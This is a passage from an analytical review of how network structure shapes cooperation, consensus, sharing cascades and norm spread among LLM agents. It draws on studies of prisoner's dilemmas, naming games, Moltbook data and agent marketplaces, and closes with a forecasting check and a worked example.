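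Qiu also removed pieces of information from the prompts. Leaving out the sentence about what share of an agent's neighbours had cooperated cut mutual cooperation from about 45 to about 25 per cent on all the networks. Removing the history of play between two agents hardly changed how much they cooperated in separate two-player games. These agents responded strongly to how common cooperation was around them, but little to how a particular partner had treated them. A mean-field model can include the response to neighbours' cooperation by using the population average as an estimate for each neighbourhood.

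All four networks in the comparison are fixed, so it can't show how much keeping the same partners affects cooperation. Cooperation on the regular network might have been just as high if Qiu had reshuffled its links every round.

### When strategies spread by copying

The theory of network reciprocity assumes that successful strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour. The agents in the experiments so far decided independently in each round, so the theory might not apply to them. Two studies from 2026 add copying to the model.

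*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* studied fifty GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. The agents followed strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi, and these prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network tested. It was highest on scale-free networks and swung between extremes on complete and star networks.

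On most of the networks, strategies that cooperated more also had higher fitness. The exceptions were the star and the complete network, which links every agent to every other and so is a well-mixed population. This fits the theory well, since under death-birth updating with weak selection, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation on either network.

The match suggests, but doesn't establish, that clusters were responsible. Reward and punishment in a repeated game can sustain cooperation without clusters, and cooperation persisted here on the complete network. An agent on that network also has 49 partners, so the comparison changes the number of partners as well as who can copy whom. A reshuffled version of the scale-free network would separate these effects. Language also mattered. Hindi populations drifted towards defection, and French ones were the most volatile.

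de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, mix copying with other influences. Each of 40 agents has a propensity to cooperate, which it adjusts after every round. Imitation of neighbours has a weight of 40 per cent, the agent's own payoff 35 per cent and advice from a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, 25 per cent. The game has the same payoffs as Qiu's. At round 30 of 50, the researchers set the propensity of 15 per cent of the agents to zero.

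Over the last ten rounds, cooperation averaged 59.5 per cent on a small-world network, 54.8 per cent on a random one and 46.0 per cent on a scale-free one. The authors credit the small-world network's tight local groups with protecting cooperators. But each figure comes from a single run, and cooperation was about 68 per cent on all three networks just before the disruption. The differences appeared only afterwards, so they may partly reflect which six agents the disruption happened to affect.

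The payoff component offers a simpler explanation than clusters for the level of cooperation. It moves an agent towards cooperation whenever the agent earns a lot per game, even by defecting. A defector whose neighbours all cooperate earns 5 per game, which moves its propensity to cooperate towards 92 per cent, while a cooperator with the same neighbours earns 3, which moves it towards only 69 per cent. A mean-field calculation, which leaves out clusters, predicts that cooperation would settle at about 57 per cent in a large well-mixed population whose agents followed this component alone. This is close to the level the full model produced on the small-world network.

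With imitation as the only influence, cooperation on that network fell to 11.3 per cent. The paper presents this as evidence that imitation must be combined with the other two components. The theory would also predict this result, because the ratio that replaces b/c in games without a single benefit and cost is 7/3 here, or about 2.33, and agents had six neighbours on average. The ratio is the same in Qiu's game, where agents had about four neighbours. Neither study used payoffs at which the theory predicts that a network would help cooperators, so neither could fairly test network reciprocity.

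### Differences between models

The choice of language model often changes cooperation more than the network does. On de Curtò and de Zarzà's small-world network, with everything else unchanged, cooperation ended at 60.3 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B, 57.3 per cent with Hermes 4 70B, and 33.8 per cent with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. This 26.5-point range is about twice the gap between their most and least cooperative networks, even though the model's advice had only a quarter of the weight in each adjustment.

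Qiu found a similar spread without any network. When two agents played each other for 20 rounds, Llama 3.2 cooperated 49.0 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 29.9 per cent and Qwen 2.5 27.8 per cent. The personality in the prompt mattered more than the model. Llama agents with a "feeling" type cooperated 76.4 per cent of the time, and those with a "thinking" type 21.7 per cent.

These differences were larger on the networks. On the regular network, both agents cooperated on 47.8 per cent of links with Llama, 14.3 per cent with Gemma and 6.3 per cent with Qwen. Shortcuts made little difference for Gemma and Qwen, where cooperation was only about one percentage point lower with half the links redirected. Of the four networks, the scale-free one had the most cooperation for Gemma.

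Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues likewise found that cooperation varied widely among their nine models on the same lattice, with Qwen3 32B cooperating the most. Versions of Llama 3.1 with modified safety training also behaved differently from the originals. Part of the variation could come from the software, which recorded cooperation if a model failed ten times to give a valid answer. This never happened with Llama 4, but it might have raised the measured cooperation of weaker models.

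A developer who wants agents to cooperate can also change the rules under which they interact. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation among language models in social dilemmas. Fixed partners could be compared with these mechanisms in the same way, provided that each model also played with reshuffled partners. Without that control, a model's readiness to cooperate with anyone could be mistaken for an effect of the fixed network.

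## Where have well-mixed forecasts of AI agents gone wrong on networks?

Two studies from late 2026 compare well-mixed forecasts with what AI agents do on networks. In one, agents try to settle on the same word, and in the other they decide whether to share a post. No agent in either study gains by exploiting another, so the studies test the forecasting method, not network reciprocity.

In the word game, the forecast failed because the equation ignored correlations between neighbours, even though it represented each agent's behaviour correctly. In the sharing study, the equation worked well on the network, and forecasts failed only when they used behaviour measured in the wrong setting.

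### Agreement that depends on keeping the same partners

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) extended Flint and colleagues' study of the naming game from well-mixed populations to networks. As before, two agents score points if they pick the same word, and simulated agents draw their words from the probabilities measured for every possible memory of their last five games. This made it possible to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, based on four language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven word pairs.

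Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" produced the clearest failure. The table gives the share of runs with 10,000 agents that reached agreement.

| Population | "young" or "old" | "less" or "more" |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0% | 0% |
| Network with large hubs, average degree 8.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Network with nearly equal degrees, average 4.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Random regular graph, degree 4 | 100% | 0% |
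| The last two networks, reshuffled | 0% | 0% |

The mean-field equation's forecast is correct for the well-mixed population. Flint and colleagues had found that, in the equation, agreement on one of the words "young" and "old" is unstable, and agreement on the other is on the borderline between stable and unstable. The well-mixed populations had still not agreed after 100,000 rounds, where a round gives each agent two games on average. On the random regular graph, the same forecast is wrong at every population size tested. Agreement there took a median of 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and 79 with 100,000.

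Passaro and colleagues redrew all the links before every game. On a random regular graph, every agent then plays equally often, against partners picked at random. This is effectively a well-mixed population, and the same equation applies whatever the degree. The fixed graph differs only in keeping partners together, so its agreement has to come from correlations that build up between them. Reshuffling didn't always prevent agreement, though, and Llama agents choosing between "African" and "White" still reached it every time.

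Passaro and colleagues don't explain how the correlations produce agreement on "young" or "old". One plausible explanation is that the agents have short memories, so partners who meet often remember many of the same games and can reinforce each other's choice. An agent with four partners must have met at least one of them twice in its last five games. With more partners, this overlap shrinks, and so does the effect. Populations of 200 eventually agree even when well-mixed, but the average time to agreement rose from 51 rounds with four partners per agent to 2,160 rounds when well-mixed. On a logarithmic scale, half of that increase had happened by about 13 partners.

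Fixed networks can also keep a population divided. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash choose every move in groups of 16 agents, each with three fixed neighbours and ten letters to choose from. Groups on centralised or locally clustered networks kept more competing letters than groups on more evenly connected ones. When agents remembered more games, the centralised groups settled faster, but into a lasting split. All eight networks had the same size and degree, so a well-mixed forecast would be the same for all of them. The study did not test changing partners, so it does not show how the divided groups would have behaved under that condition.

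### Slower agreement and different winners

For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest in the well-mixed population and slowest on the random regular graph. QwQ agents with four partners took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in the well-mixed population, depending on the words, while those with 16 partners never took more than 1.8 times as long. A reshuffled random regular graph behaves like a well-mixed population, so all of this delay must come from keeping the same partners.

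Passaro and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping the same neighbours on the network with large hubs. Reshuffling the links sped up agreement in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, and slowed it in three. The median reduction in time to agreement was 14 per cent overall and 45 per cent for the ten slowest combinations. They suggest that fixed neighbours settle on local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population. Correlations between neighbours therefore usually delay agreement, although for "young" and "old" they made it possible. Llama agents showed no consistent ranking of networks by speed, and for three word pairs they were fastest on the network where the other models were slowest.

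Apart from the two Llama pairs in the table, the same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 combinations, and both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In well-mixed populations, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger populations. On the random regular graph, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. "Tall" beat "short" almost every time when agents mixed freely, but lost almost every time on the random regular graph. These reversals became more reliable as populations grew, which rules out chance in small populations as the cause.

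For 100,000 agents on the random regular graph, the well-mixed forecast got the final outcome wrong in only three of 44 combinations, but no one could have identified those three from the forecast alone. In the well-mixed population, a win for "she" looked as certain as any other result.

### Overturning an established word

A committed minority, a group of agents that always use one word, can convert a population that has agreed on another. Passaro and colleagues measured the smallest randomly placed minority that converted a population of 10,000 in at least half of the runs. The figures below are medians over word pairs. The "preferred" word is the one that tends to win in a well-mixed population.

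| Model | Word to overturn | Random regular graph | Nearly equal degrees | Large hubs | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
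| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For Phi-4, a well-mixed test would suggest that overturning the preferred word takes about 2,880 agents out of 10,000, more than twice the 1,280 that are enough on the random regular graph. Llama's preferred word, by contrast, is harder to overturn on the networks than in the well-mixed population. No rule of thumb can safely convert a well-mixed figure into a network one, because even the direction of the correction depends on the model.

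The position of the committed agents also matters. On the network with large hubs, the median minority across all models and words was 2.6 per cent when its members occupied the hubs, 16.0 per cent when they were placed at random and 34.9 per cent when they occupied the agents with the fewest links. A well-mixed forecast can't distinguish these cases. A degree-based theory could at least represent them, and it handles part of a hub's influence well. Passaro and colleagues tracked how early agents of different degree reached 80 per cent successful games, and found that hubs had a small lead that was almost the same with fixed and reshuffled links. Hubs led because they played more often, and correlations with their neighbours contributed little.

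### Two contacts in ten, or twenty in a hundred

The agents in the naming game remember the same number of games however many partners they have, and their prompts do not mention a network, so it is reasonable to measure their behaviour once and use the result for all of them. Many other agents will see what all their contacts have done, and an agent with a hundred contacts will then get a different prompt from an agent with ten.

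Fabian Baumann and Michele Starnini studied that situation in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Their agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They prompted each agent to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. The prompt contained a post and stated that m of the k accounts the agent follows support it, and the agent had to answer yes or no to sharing it. They used four short political posts, two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on the right to own a gun.

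Their response function f(m, k) is the probability that an agent says yes when m of its k contacts have shared. They estimated it from 200 queries for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, or about two million queries per post.

Standard models of how behaviour spreads often assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have adopted it. Under that assumption, two contacts out of ten should have the same effect as twenty out of a hundred, because both are 20 per cent. In the measurements, an agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when it saw 2 of 10 contacts share it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when it saw 20 of 100 do so. For the post at 94 per cent, a model that assigns both agents the same probability must be wrong by at least 46 percentage points for one of them.

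A rule based on the number of sharing contacts does no better. For the post about guns, one sharing contact always persuaded an agent with two contacts, and persuaded an agent with three contacts 82 per cent of the time. Yet two sharing contacts out of ten had almost no effect. Agents with many contacts generally needed a smaller fraction of them to share, which fits De Marzo and colleagues' finding that group size changes how strongly an agent follows a majority.

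### From one agent's response to a cascade

In the full simulations, a fraction ρ₀ of 1,000 agents starts by sharing the post. Each remaining agent decides again whether to share it each time another of its contacts does, and an agent that has shared the post never takes it back. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

Because agents get repeated chances, the probability that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have done so is

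F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)][1 − f(2, k)] … [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if the agent had a 0.2 chance of sharing at each of three exposures, it would end up sharing with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent.

The mean-field theory then follows links. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that shares. If p_k is the fraction of agents with degree k and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, the forecast solves

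q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k (k p_k/⟨k⟩) A(k, q).

The weight k p_k/⟨k⟩ is there because an agent with twice as many links is twice as likely to be at the end of one. A(k, q) is the chance that an agent of degree k shares when each of its other k − 1 neighbours does so with probability q:

A(k, q) = Σ_m C(k − 1, m) q^m (1 − q)^(k−1−m) F(m, k),

where m runs from 0 to k − 1 and C(k − 1, m) counts the ways of choosing m sharing neighbours out of k − 1. Once q is known, the same kind of average over all k neighbours gives the final share of agents that have shared.

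To apply the equation to a simple case, suppose every agent has three contacts and the cascade has just begun. Each new sharer exposes two other agents, and each of those shares with probability f(1, 3). For the gun post, that gives 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 new sharers per sharer, so even a tiny cascade grows. For the post "Migration must be limited", it gives 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so a small cascade dies out. These figures change on the study's random networks, where agents have different numbers of contacts. With an average of two contacts per agent, the figure for the gun post was 0.79, close enough to 1 that starting with about 1.6 per cent of agents was enough for the cascade to reach 73 per cent.

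Baumann and Starnini compared the theory with agents that queried the language model at every decision, on two random networks with average degrees of 2 and 5 and a scale-free network with an average degree of about 6. They ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and starting share. The theory closely matched the cascades' final sizes and the starting shares at which they took off, apart from some blurring near those points and a slightly earlier spread for two posts.

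The match is less surprising than it may seem. These agents have no memory and receive only the post, m and k, so a complete table of f(m, k) describes them fully. The theory's assumption of independent neighbours also suits this process unusually well. The networks have few triangles or other short loops, so an agent's neighbours can influence one another only through the agent itself. The agent passes nothing on until it shares, and the equation leaves out the link through which it would pass anything back. Sharing is irreversible, so neighbours cannot keep changing each other's minds, as partners do in the naming game. Baumann and Starnini expect the theory to lose accuracy on networks with many triangles.

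### What happens when the response ignores degree

To test how much the degree mattered, Baumann and Starnini replaced f(m, k) with simpler responses and left the theory unchanged. One averaged the measured curves over all the degrees in the network and used only the fraction of contacts that had shared. The other gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts, which imitates a measurement in one large, fully connected group. For an agent with fewer contacts, this response can be matched by either the fraction or the number of contacts that have shared.

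The table shows the results for the scale-free network. The errors are average differences in the final share of sharers, compared with the theory that uses the full response.

| Post | Starting share needed to reach half the network | Error with averaged response (points) | Error with large-group response, by fraction | Error with large-group response, by number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 6.1% | 19 | 19 | 65 |
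| Stop migration | 13.3% | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| Defund the police | 9.9% | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Right to own a gun | 4.4% | 15 | 15 | 70 |

With the averaged response, at most 1 per cent of agents are needed to start a cascade, which is far too few. The average counts each degree (number of contacts) once, however many agents have it. Only 11 per cent of the agents have ten or more contacts, but their degrees supply 94 per cent of the average, so most agents get a response close to a hub's.

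An unweighted average over degrees is a poor choice for a network like this, and it exaggerates the forecast error. Across all twelve combinations of post and network, its average error was 14.0 points. Weighting each degree by the number of agents that have it cut this to 9.0, and weighting by how often a link leads to an agent with that degree cut it to 7.6. Neither weighting reduced the error below about 3 points in any combination.

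The errors also don't all run in the same direction. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the averaged response put the chance that an agent with one sharing contact out of three would share at 45 per cent, when the measured chance was 82 per cent. The forecast missed a cascade that spread through most of the network, and was too low by up to 50 percentage points. Baumann and Starnini also tried to correct the forecasts using the network's degrees and a single number for how strongly the response depends on degree. This failed because the error per unit of that number differed about twofold between posts on the same network.

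When every agent has the same degree, the averaged response is exact because there is nothing to average. The large-group response still fails, with errors of 16 to 66 points on networks where all agents had between 6 and 12 contacts. Measuring an agent with 155 contacts and then deploying it with seven is enough to cause the problem, even when degrees are equal.

Other work suggests that an agent's response depends heavily on the prompt as well as on its degree. Baumann and Starnini used only one model, one prompt and four posts. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put the same Mistral model on a square lattice, told each agent whether its four neighbours were in the state "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like. The model's bias towards "yes" mostly outweighed the influence of its neighbours. The fitted values imply that, at a sampling temperature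 of 0.4, it would answer "yes" about four times in five even with all four neighbours at "no". In Baumann and Starnini's sharing study, it almost never said yes when only a small fraction of its contacts had shared. A response function describes a model with a particular prompt, and agents with memories or different personas would need more detailed functions.

### Telling the two errors apart

Measuring how agents' responses depend on their number of contacts fixes the sharing forecasts. Degree-based mean-field theory can use that measurement, and the resulting forecasts work on networks like those in the study.

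A degree-based theory does not improve the forecast for "young" and "old". Every agent on a random regular graph has the same number of neighbours, so the theory makes the same forecast as a well-mixed one. Passaro and colleagues also write down a more detailed mean-field theory that tracks each agent separately and uses the exact list of links, but it can't produce the agreement either. All agents start with empty memories, follow the same probabilities and have four neighbours, so their equations stay identical and reduce to the well-mixed equation. The theory leaves out the shared history of particular pairs of partners. A pair approximation would keep some of that information, and Passaro and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement, but they did not test whether it recovers the agreement.

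A forecaster can tell the two errors apart by simulating the measured response on the actual network, without a mean-field equation. If the simulation reproduces what the agents do and the equation does not, the equation is leaving out correlations. If the simulation is also wrong, the response was probably measured in the wrong context, and a better equation won't help. Checking the simulation against the agents requires at least some runs in which the language model makes every decision on the network. Baumann and Starnini did such runs, while Passaro and colleagues relied on an earlier check by Flint and colleagues, which used well-mixed populations.

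Without these steps, a gap between a mean-field forecast and a network model is hard to interpret. El and colleagues found such a gap on maths questions as well as political ones. In predicting GPT-4o-mini agents' next answers to new maths questions, the mean-field version scored 65.4 per cent and the best network version scored 86.2 per cent. As with the political questions, correlations may account for only part of that gap.

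## Would clusters of cooperators form among deployed AI agents?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the networks, the payoffs and often the rule for copying, but in real deployments these depend on platforms, developers and users. For clusters of cooperators to survive in the way the theory describes, agents must keep the same few partners and copy the successful ones, and cooperation must bring a large enough benefit for the number of partners they have. No study of deployed agents has yet measured all three conditions. Copying seems the least likely to hold, because the people who run agents can choose models and prompts from anywhere.

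### Who deals with whom on Moltbook

The most detailed data come from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities and comment on each other's posts, much as people do on Reddit.

Few of these contacts go both ways. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 19.7 per cent of links between agents were mutual in the first three and a half days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) found about 1 per cent over the first twelve days, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found 3.3 per cent over forty days. *Let There Be Claws* counted only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post, so its figure is a lower bound.

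Activity centres on two kinds of hub. Price and colleagues ranked accounts by how much they commented on others and by how many comments they received, and no account was in the top 20 of both rankings. One account commented on the posts of 3,473 others, while no account received comments from more than 423.

Most accounts also disappear quickly. In the twelve-day data, 46.3 per cent of accounts acted only once, and the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the platform for eight months and found that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week, then fell by more than 90 per cent.

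In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) grouped each post's author with everyone who commented within the same hour. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally agents took part in these groups. The coefficient is 0 if everyone takes part equally and close to 1 if a few agents account for nearly all participation. It was 0.863 on Moltbook and 0.371 among 403 people wearing proximity sensors at a conference.

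Lu and colleagues write that 93.5 per cent of Moltbook posts get no replies. This is probably a mistake, because Holtz reports the same percentage for comments without replies and found that 94.6 per cent of posts got at least one comment. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' longer record, 40.4 per cent of posts got a comment.

Lu and colleagues also flagged 66.1 per cent of the 174,458 active accounts as probable puppets because they showed at least one of four warning signs. Only 37.0 per cent showed two or more. Most of the flags came from near-duplicate text or from posts less than a second apart, and such rapid posting is weak evidence on a platform built for automated accounts. Removing the flagged accounts shrank the average group from 9.9 agents to 5.5, which fits the researchers' claim that the removal made the network's structure worse. But the Gini coefficient also fell, to 0.781, so participation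 became slightly more equal.

Moltbook therefore offers agents few lasting partners. It also has no obvious social dilemma, since agents earn nothing for taking part, as Zerhoudi and colleagues point out. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites Yee and Sharma's finding of a 6.7 per cent success rate on cooperative tasks there, but agents can fail at a joint task without being tempted to defect.

### A mean-field forecast for Moltbook

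Lu and colleagues used their measurements to forecast whether a norm could spread on Moltbook. Let ρ be the share of agents that follow the norm. Their mean-field equation has the form

dρ/dt = −μρ + (1 − ρ)(Aρ + Gρ²),

where μ is the rate at which agents drop the norm, A is the strength of one-to-one influence and G is the strength of group influence. If A is below μ, a norm with few followers dies out. One with many followers can still survive, provided that

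√(G/μ) > 1 + √(1 − A/μ).

For example, if A is half of μ, G has to be more than 2.9 times μ. Lu and colleagues call a network subcritical if its group influence is too weak for this. Their measure of how far a network strengthens group influence is

Φ = closure × (1 + αJ) × (1 + CV²) × equality.

Lu and colleagues measured four quantities, which they call closure, J, CV and equality. Closure is the share of connected trios that also meet as a group, J is the overlap between the contacts of agents that meet, and CV measures how much agents differ in the number of groups they join. Equality is high when the members of a group are about equally active across the platform. Lu and colleagues set α at 2 by fitting it to the conference data, then used the same conference as the human benchmark. Φ was 0.65 for Moltbook, below their threshold, and 1.25 for the conference, above it.

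The difference between the two networks is better supported than the forecast. When the researchers varied α and two settings for agents' limited attention, the conference's Φ was more than 1.5 times Moltbook's in all 500 combinations, but the conference was above the threshold and Moltbook below it in only 31 per cent. The forecast also depends on μ and on the basic rates of influence behind A and G. The study did not measure how readily Moltbook's agents adopt or drop norms.

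Norms can also spread when group influence is weak. If A is greater than μ, a norm spreads from any starting share without help from groups. In Lu and colleagues' equation, A is proportional to 1 + CV², so hubs make one-to-one spread easier. A Gini coefficient of 0.863 implies that this factor is at least 3.2. In the researchers' calculation, giving Moltbook the conference's more equal degrees lowers Φ, although they say that unequal degrees suppress the spread of norms.

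The study then ran 1,040 simulations of 100 agents each, with 20 runs for every combination of four kinds of interaction and 13 starting shares of norm followers. Agents met in pairs, in pairs that both had to accept, in groups of three or in groups of five. None of these networks had Moltbook's hubs. The adoption rule also changed with group size. In pairs, an agent had a 5 per cent chance of adopting the norm after meeting one follower, while in larger groups it needed a majority of followers. The simulations therefore can't separate the effect of the network from that of the rule.

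When 5 per cent of agents followed the norm at the start, it spread to 91 per cent in pairs but only 1.6 per cent in groups of three. When 15 per cent followed it at the start, it spread to 96.6 per cent in groups of three. Clusters aren't needed to explain this sharp transition, because the simulation formed new groups at random in every round. The norm also spread most easily in pairs, so the results don't show that a lack of group interaction holds norms back.

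The transition was in the norm, not in cooperation. Agents also played a public goods game, in which each could put 10 tokens into a pool that was tripled and shared equally. More than 89 per cent cooperated in all four conditions. If they played in the groups described, this is unsurprising for pairs, where a contribution returns 15 tokens to the giver, and for groups of three, where it returns 10. High cooperation is harder to explain in groups of five, because the giver gets back only 6 of the 10 tokens and random groups give cooperators no protection.

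Lu and colleagues repeated the norm experiment with 22 language models. Under identical conditions, adoption of the norm ranged from almost none to almost universal, depending on the model. A forecast based on the network alone would not account for this variation.

### Marketplaces and teams of agents

Agents that buy and sell services are more likely to face a social dilemma. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million automated payments, averaging about five cents, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers over 30 days on one blockchain network. Each buyer made 689 payments on average, but the study doesn't report how many sellers each one paid. The totals imply only that the average was between about 5 and 689, so buyers could have had a few lasting partners each or formed something close to a well-mixed population with the sellers.

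The rules of a market also change the payoffs. Jin and colleagues found that some developers dealt with payment failures by withholding a service until payment cleared. Buyers then can't take the service without paying, so clusters of cooperators aren't needed to prevent that.

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) describes a network that looks more favourable to clusters of cooperators. Agents on the Pilot Protocol, a communication system made by Calin's company, can contact each other only after both agree to a trust link. The 626 agents had an average of five links each, and the network's clustering coefficient was 0.373. But a trust link is only permission to communicate, and the data are a single snapshot, so they don't show how long links last. Many links joined agents that had registered one after another, and 64 per cent of agents had a link to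 themselves, which Calin suggests may come from automated set-up scripts.

In the experimental market in *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents running on five language models hired each other for tasks such as data analysis. The hiring agent had to pay half the agreed price and could decide whether to pay the rest. Agents formed reciprocal trading relationships, so lasting partnerships can emerge without anyone assigning them.

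Whether the payoffs favour clusters depends on which act counts as cooperation. Paying the second half of the price costs the buyer exactly what the seller gains, so b/c is 1, which is too low for any network under the rule b/c > k. But the market's pricing rule implies that doing the work properly brings the buyer roughly five times what it costs the seller, before overheads, which would be enough for agents with fewer than five partners.

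Many businesses instead use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among worker agents and collects their results. If the workers never deal with each other, the network is a star. Under death-birth updating, selection does not favour cooperation on a star, however large the benefit. The theory may have little bearing on such teams, though, because one developer usually sets every agent's goals.

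### Local partners, shared strategies

Even agents with a few lasting partners may not copy those partners' strategies. An agent's strategy depends largely on its model, prompt and tools, which a developer or user usually chooses. If the agent does badly, the developer or user can consult rankings, reviews or published prompts and switch to a setup that worked for agents elsewhere.

Under the rule for agents that play with some agents and copy others, b/c > hg/l, cooperation needs a larger benefit when there are more agents to copy. For an agent with four partners, the threshold for b/c rises from 4 to 100 if its owner chooses among the set-ups of 100 agents, including the partners, instead of the partners alone. If the owner chooses among the whole population's set-ups, no benefit is large enough for cooperation.

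A shared market for models and prompts would therefore weaken network reciprocity, and could remove it. This is an inference from the formula, which assumes a large population, weak selection and death-birth updating. No study has measured whom the owners of agents copy.

Some evidence also suggests that behaviour can spread among AI agents without passing from neighbour to neighbour. Moltbook's agents fetch the same instruction file from the platform every 30 minutes, so changes to it reach the whole population at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the file's checklist, and that a redesign of the file in March halved the number of daily posts. In Diagon, agents can keep the same trading partners, but every six rounds the market removes its poorest agent and adds a copy of its richest, whether or not the two ever traded.

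Ownership could have the opposite effect. According to a security investigation cited by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. If an owner gives all its agents the same strategy and they often deal with each other, cooperators will meet other cooperators even without local copying. Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's dealings are with its owner's other agents and the rest are random. The assortment is then 0.3, and if owners copy successful strategies from across the market, cooperation spreads when 0.3b > c, or b/c > 3.33, an effect missing from a forecast that treats all partners as random.

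Agents may also learn directly from their partners, for example by remembering a method that worked for a partner. How much cooperation this could sustain depends on how often owners override what their agents have learned.

### Adding agents to support cooperation

A platform could also add agents designed to help cooperators. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, calculated how many it would need. In their model, ordinary agents representing people play a social dilemma on a network of degree k and copy each other by death-birth updating. Bots occupy a randomly chosen share p of the places. The bots never change, and in the main model the ordinary agents don't copy them.

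Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing. They still help, because they take up places that other agents would have filled, so each agent has fewer partners to pay for. In the donation game, cooperation is favoured when

b/c > 1 + (k − 1)(1 − p).

Reciprocating bots reward cooperators with b − c, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and give defectors nothing. The condition is then

b/c > k/[1 + (k − 1)p].

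Adding bots increases cooperation only up to a point. Fu and colleagues simulated 800 places on a random regular graph of degree 4, with a benefit 3.5 times the cost, and found that cooperation was highest when bots filled between 40 and 50 per cent of the places. Their approximate formula gives 42 per cent cooperation among ordinary agents without bots, rising to a peak of about 78 per cent with reciprocating bots and 56 per cent with neutral ones. Beyond the peak, additional bots separate cooperators from each other and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy.

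These results concern how many bots to add, not where to put them. Fu and colleagues also tested bots run by language models, including some placed at hubs, and again found that an intermediate number worked best. They leave finding the best positions as an open problem.

The model assumes that agents copy the same neighbours they play with. If they copy from the whole population instead, a cooperator's average lead over a defector is pb − c per game with reciprocating bots, and −(1 − p)c with neutral ones. The table compares the share of bots needed under each assumption when b = 3, c = 1 and k = 4. The first column of results uses Fu and colleagues' formulas, and the second uses the leads above.

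| Type of bot | Agents copy their neighbours | Agents copy from the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating | More than 11% | More than 33% |
| Neutral | More than 33% | No share is enough |

A platform that tested bots in a model with local copying could therefore deploy too few of them, or a kind that doesn't help.

### A check for forecasters

A forecaster who knows which agents will deal with each other can test whether lasting partners matter:

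1. Measure each agent's response function with the prompt, memory and number of partners it will have in use.
2. Simulate those responses many times on the actual, fixed network.
3. Repeat the simulations with partners reshuffled every round and everything else the same.
4. Compare the average level of cooperation and how much it fluctuates, then change the conditions slightly and compare again.

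If owners are likely to replace their agents' models or prompts, the simulations should include these replacements too, once with copying among partners and once with copying from the whole market. A few runs in which the language models make every decision can then show whether the measured responses are realistic.

In this invented example, two hundred agents work in pairs. An agent cooperates with probability 0.95 if both it and its partner cooperated in the last round, and with probability 0.15 otherwise.

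With fixed partners, a cooperating pair stays that way with probability 0.95², or 0.9025, and any other pair becomes one with probability 0.15², or 0.0225. The share of cooperating pairs, y, settles where

y = 0.9025y + 0.0225(1 − y),

which gives y = 0.1875. Overall cooperation is then 0.95 × 0.1875 + 0.15 × 0.8125, or 30 per cent.

When partners are reshuffled, the chance that two paired agents both cooperated in the last round is x², where x is the share of cooperators. Cooperation settles where x = 0.15 + 0.8x², at 17.4 per cent, which is also the mean-field forecast.

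Now suppose a small change to the prompt raises the first probability from 0.95 to 0.99.

| Chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation | Partners | Cooperation | Standard deviation, number of cooperators | Standard deviation if agents were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Fixed | 30.0% | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | Reshuffled | 17.4% | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | Fixed | 59.6% | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | Reshuffled | 17.6% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

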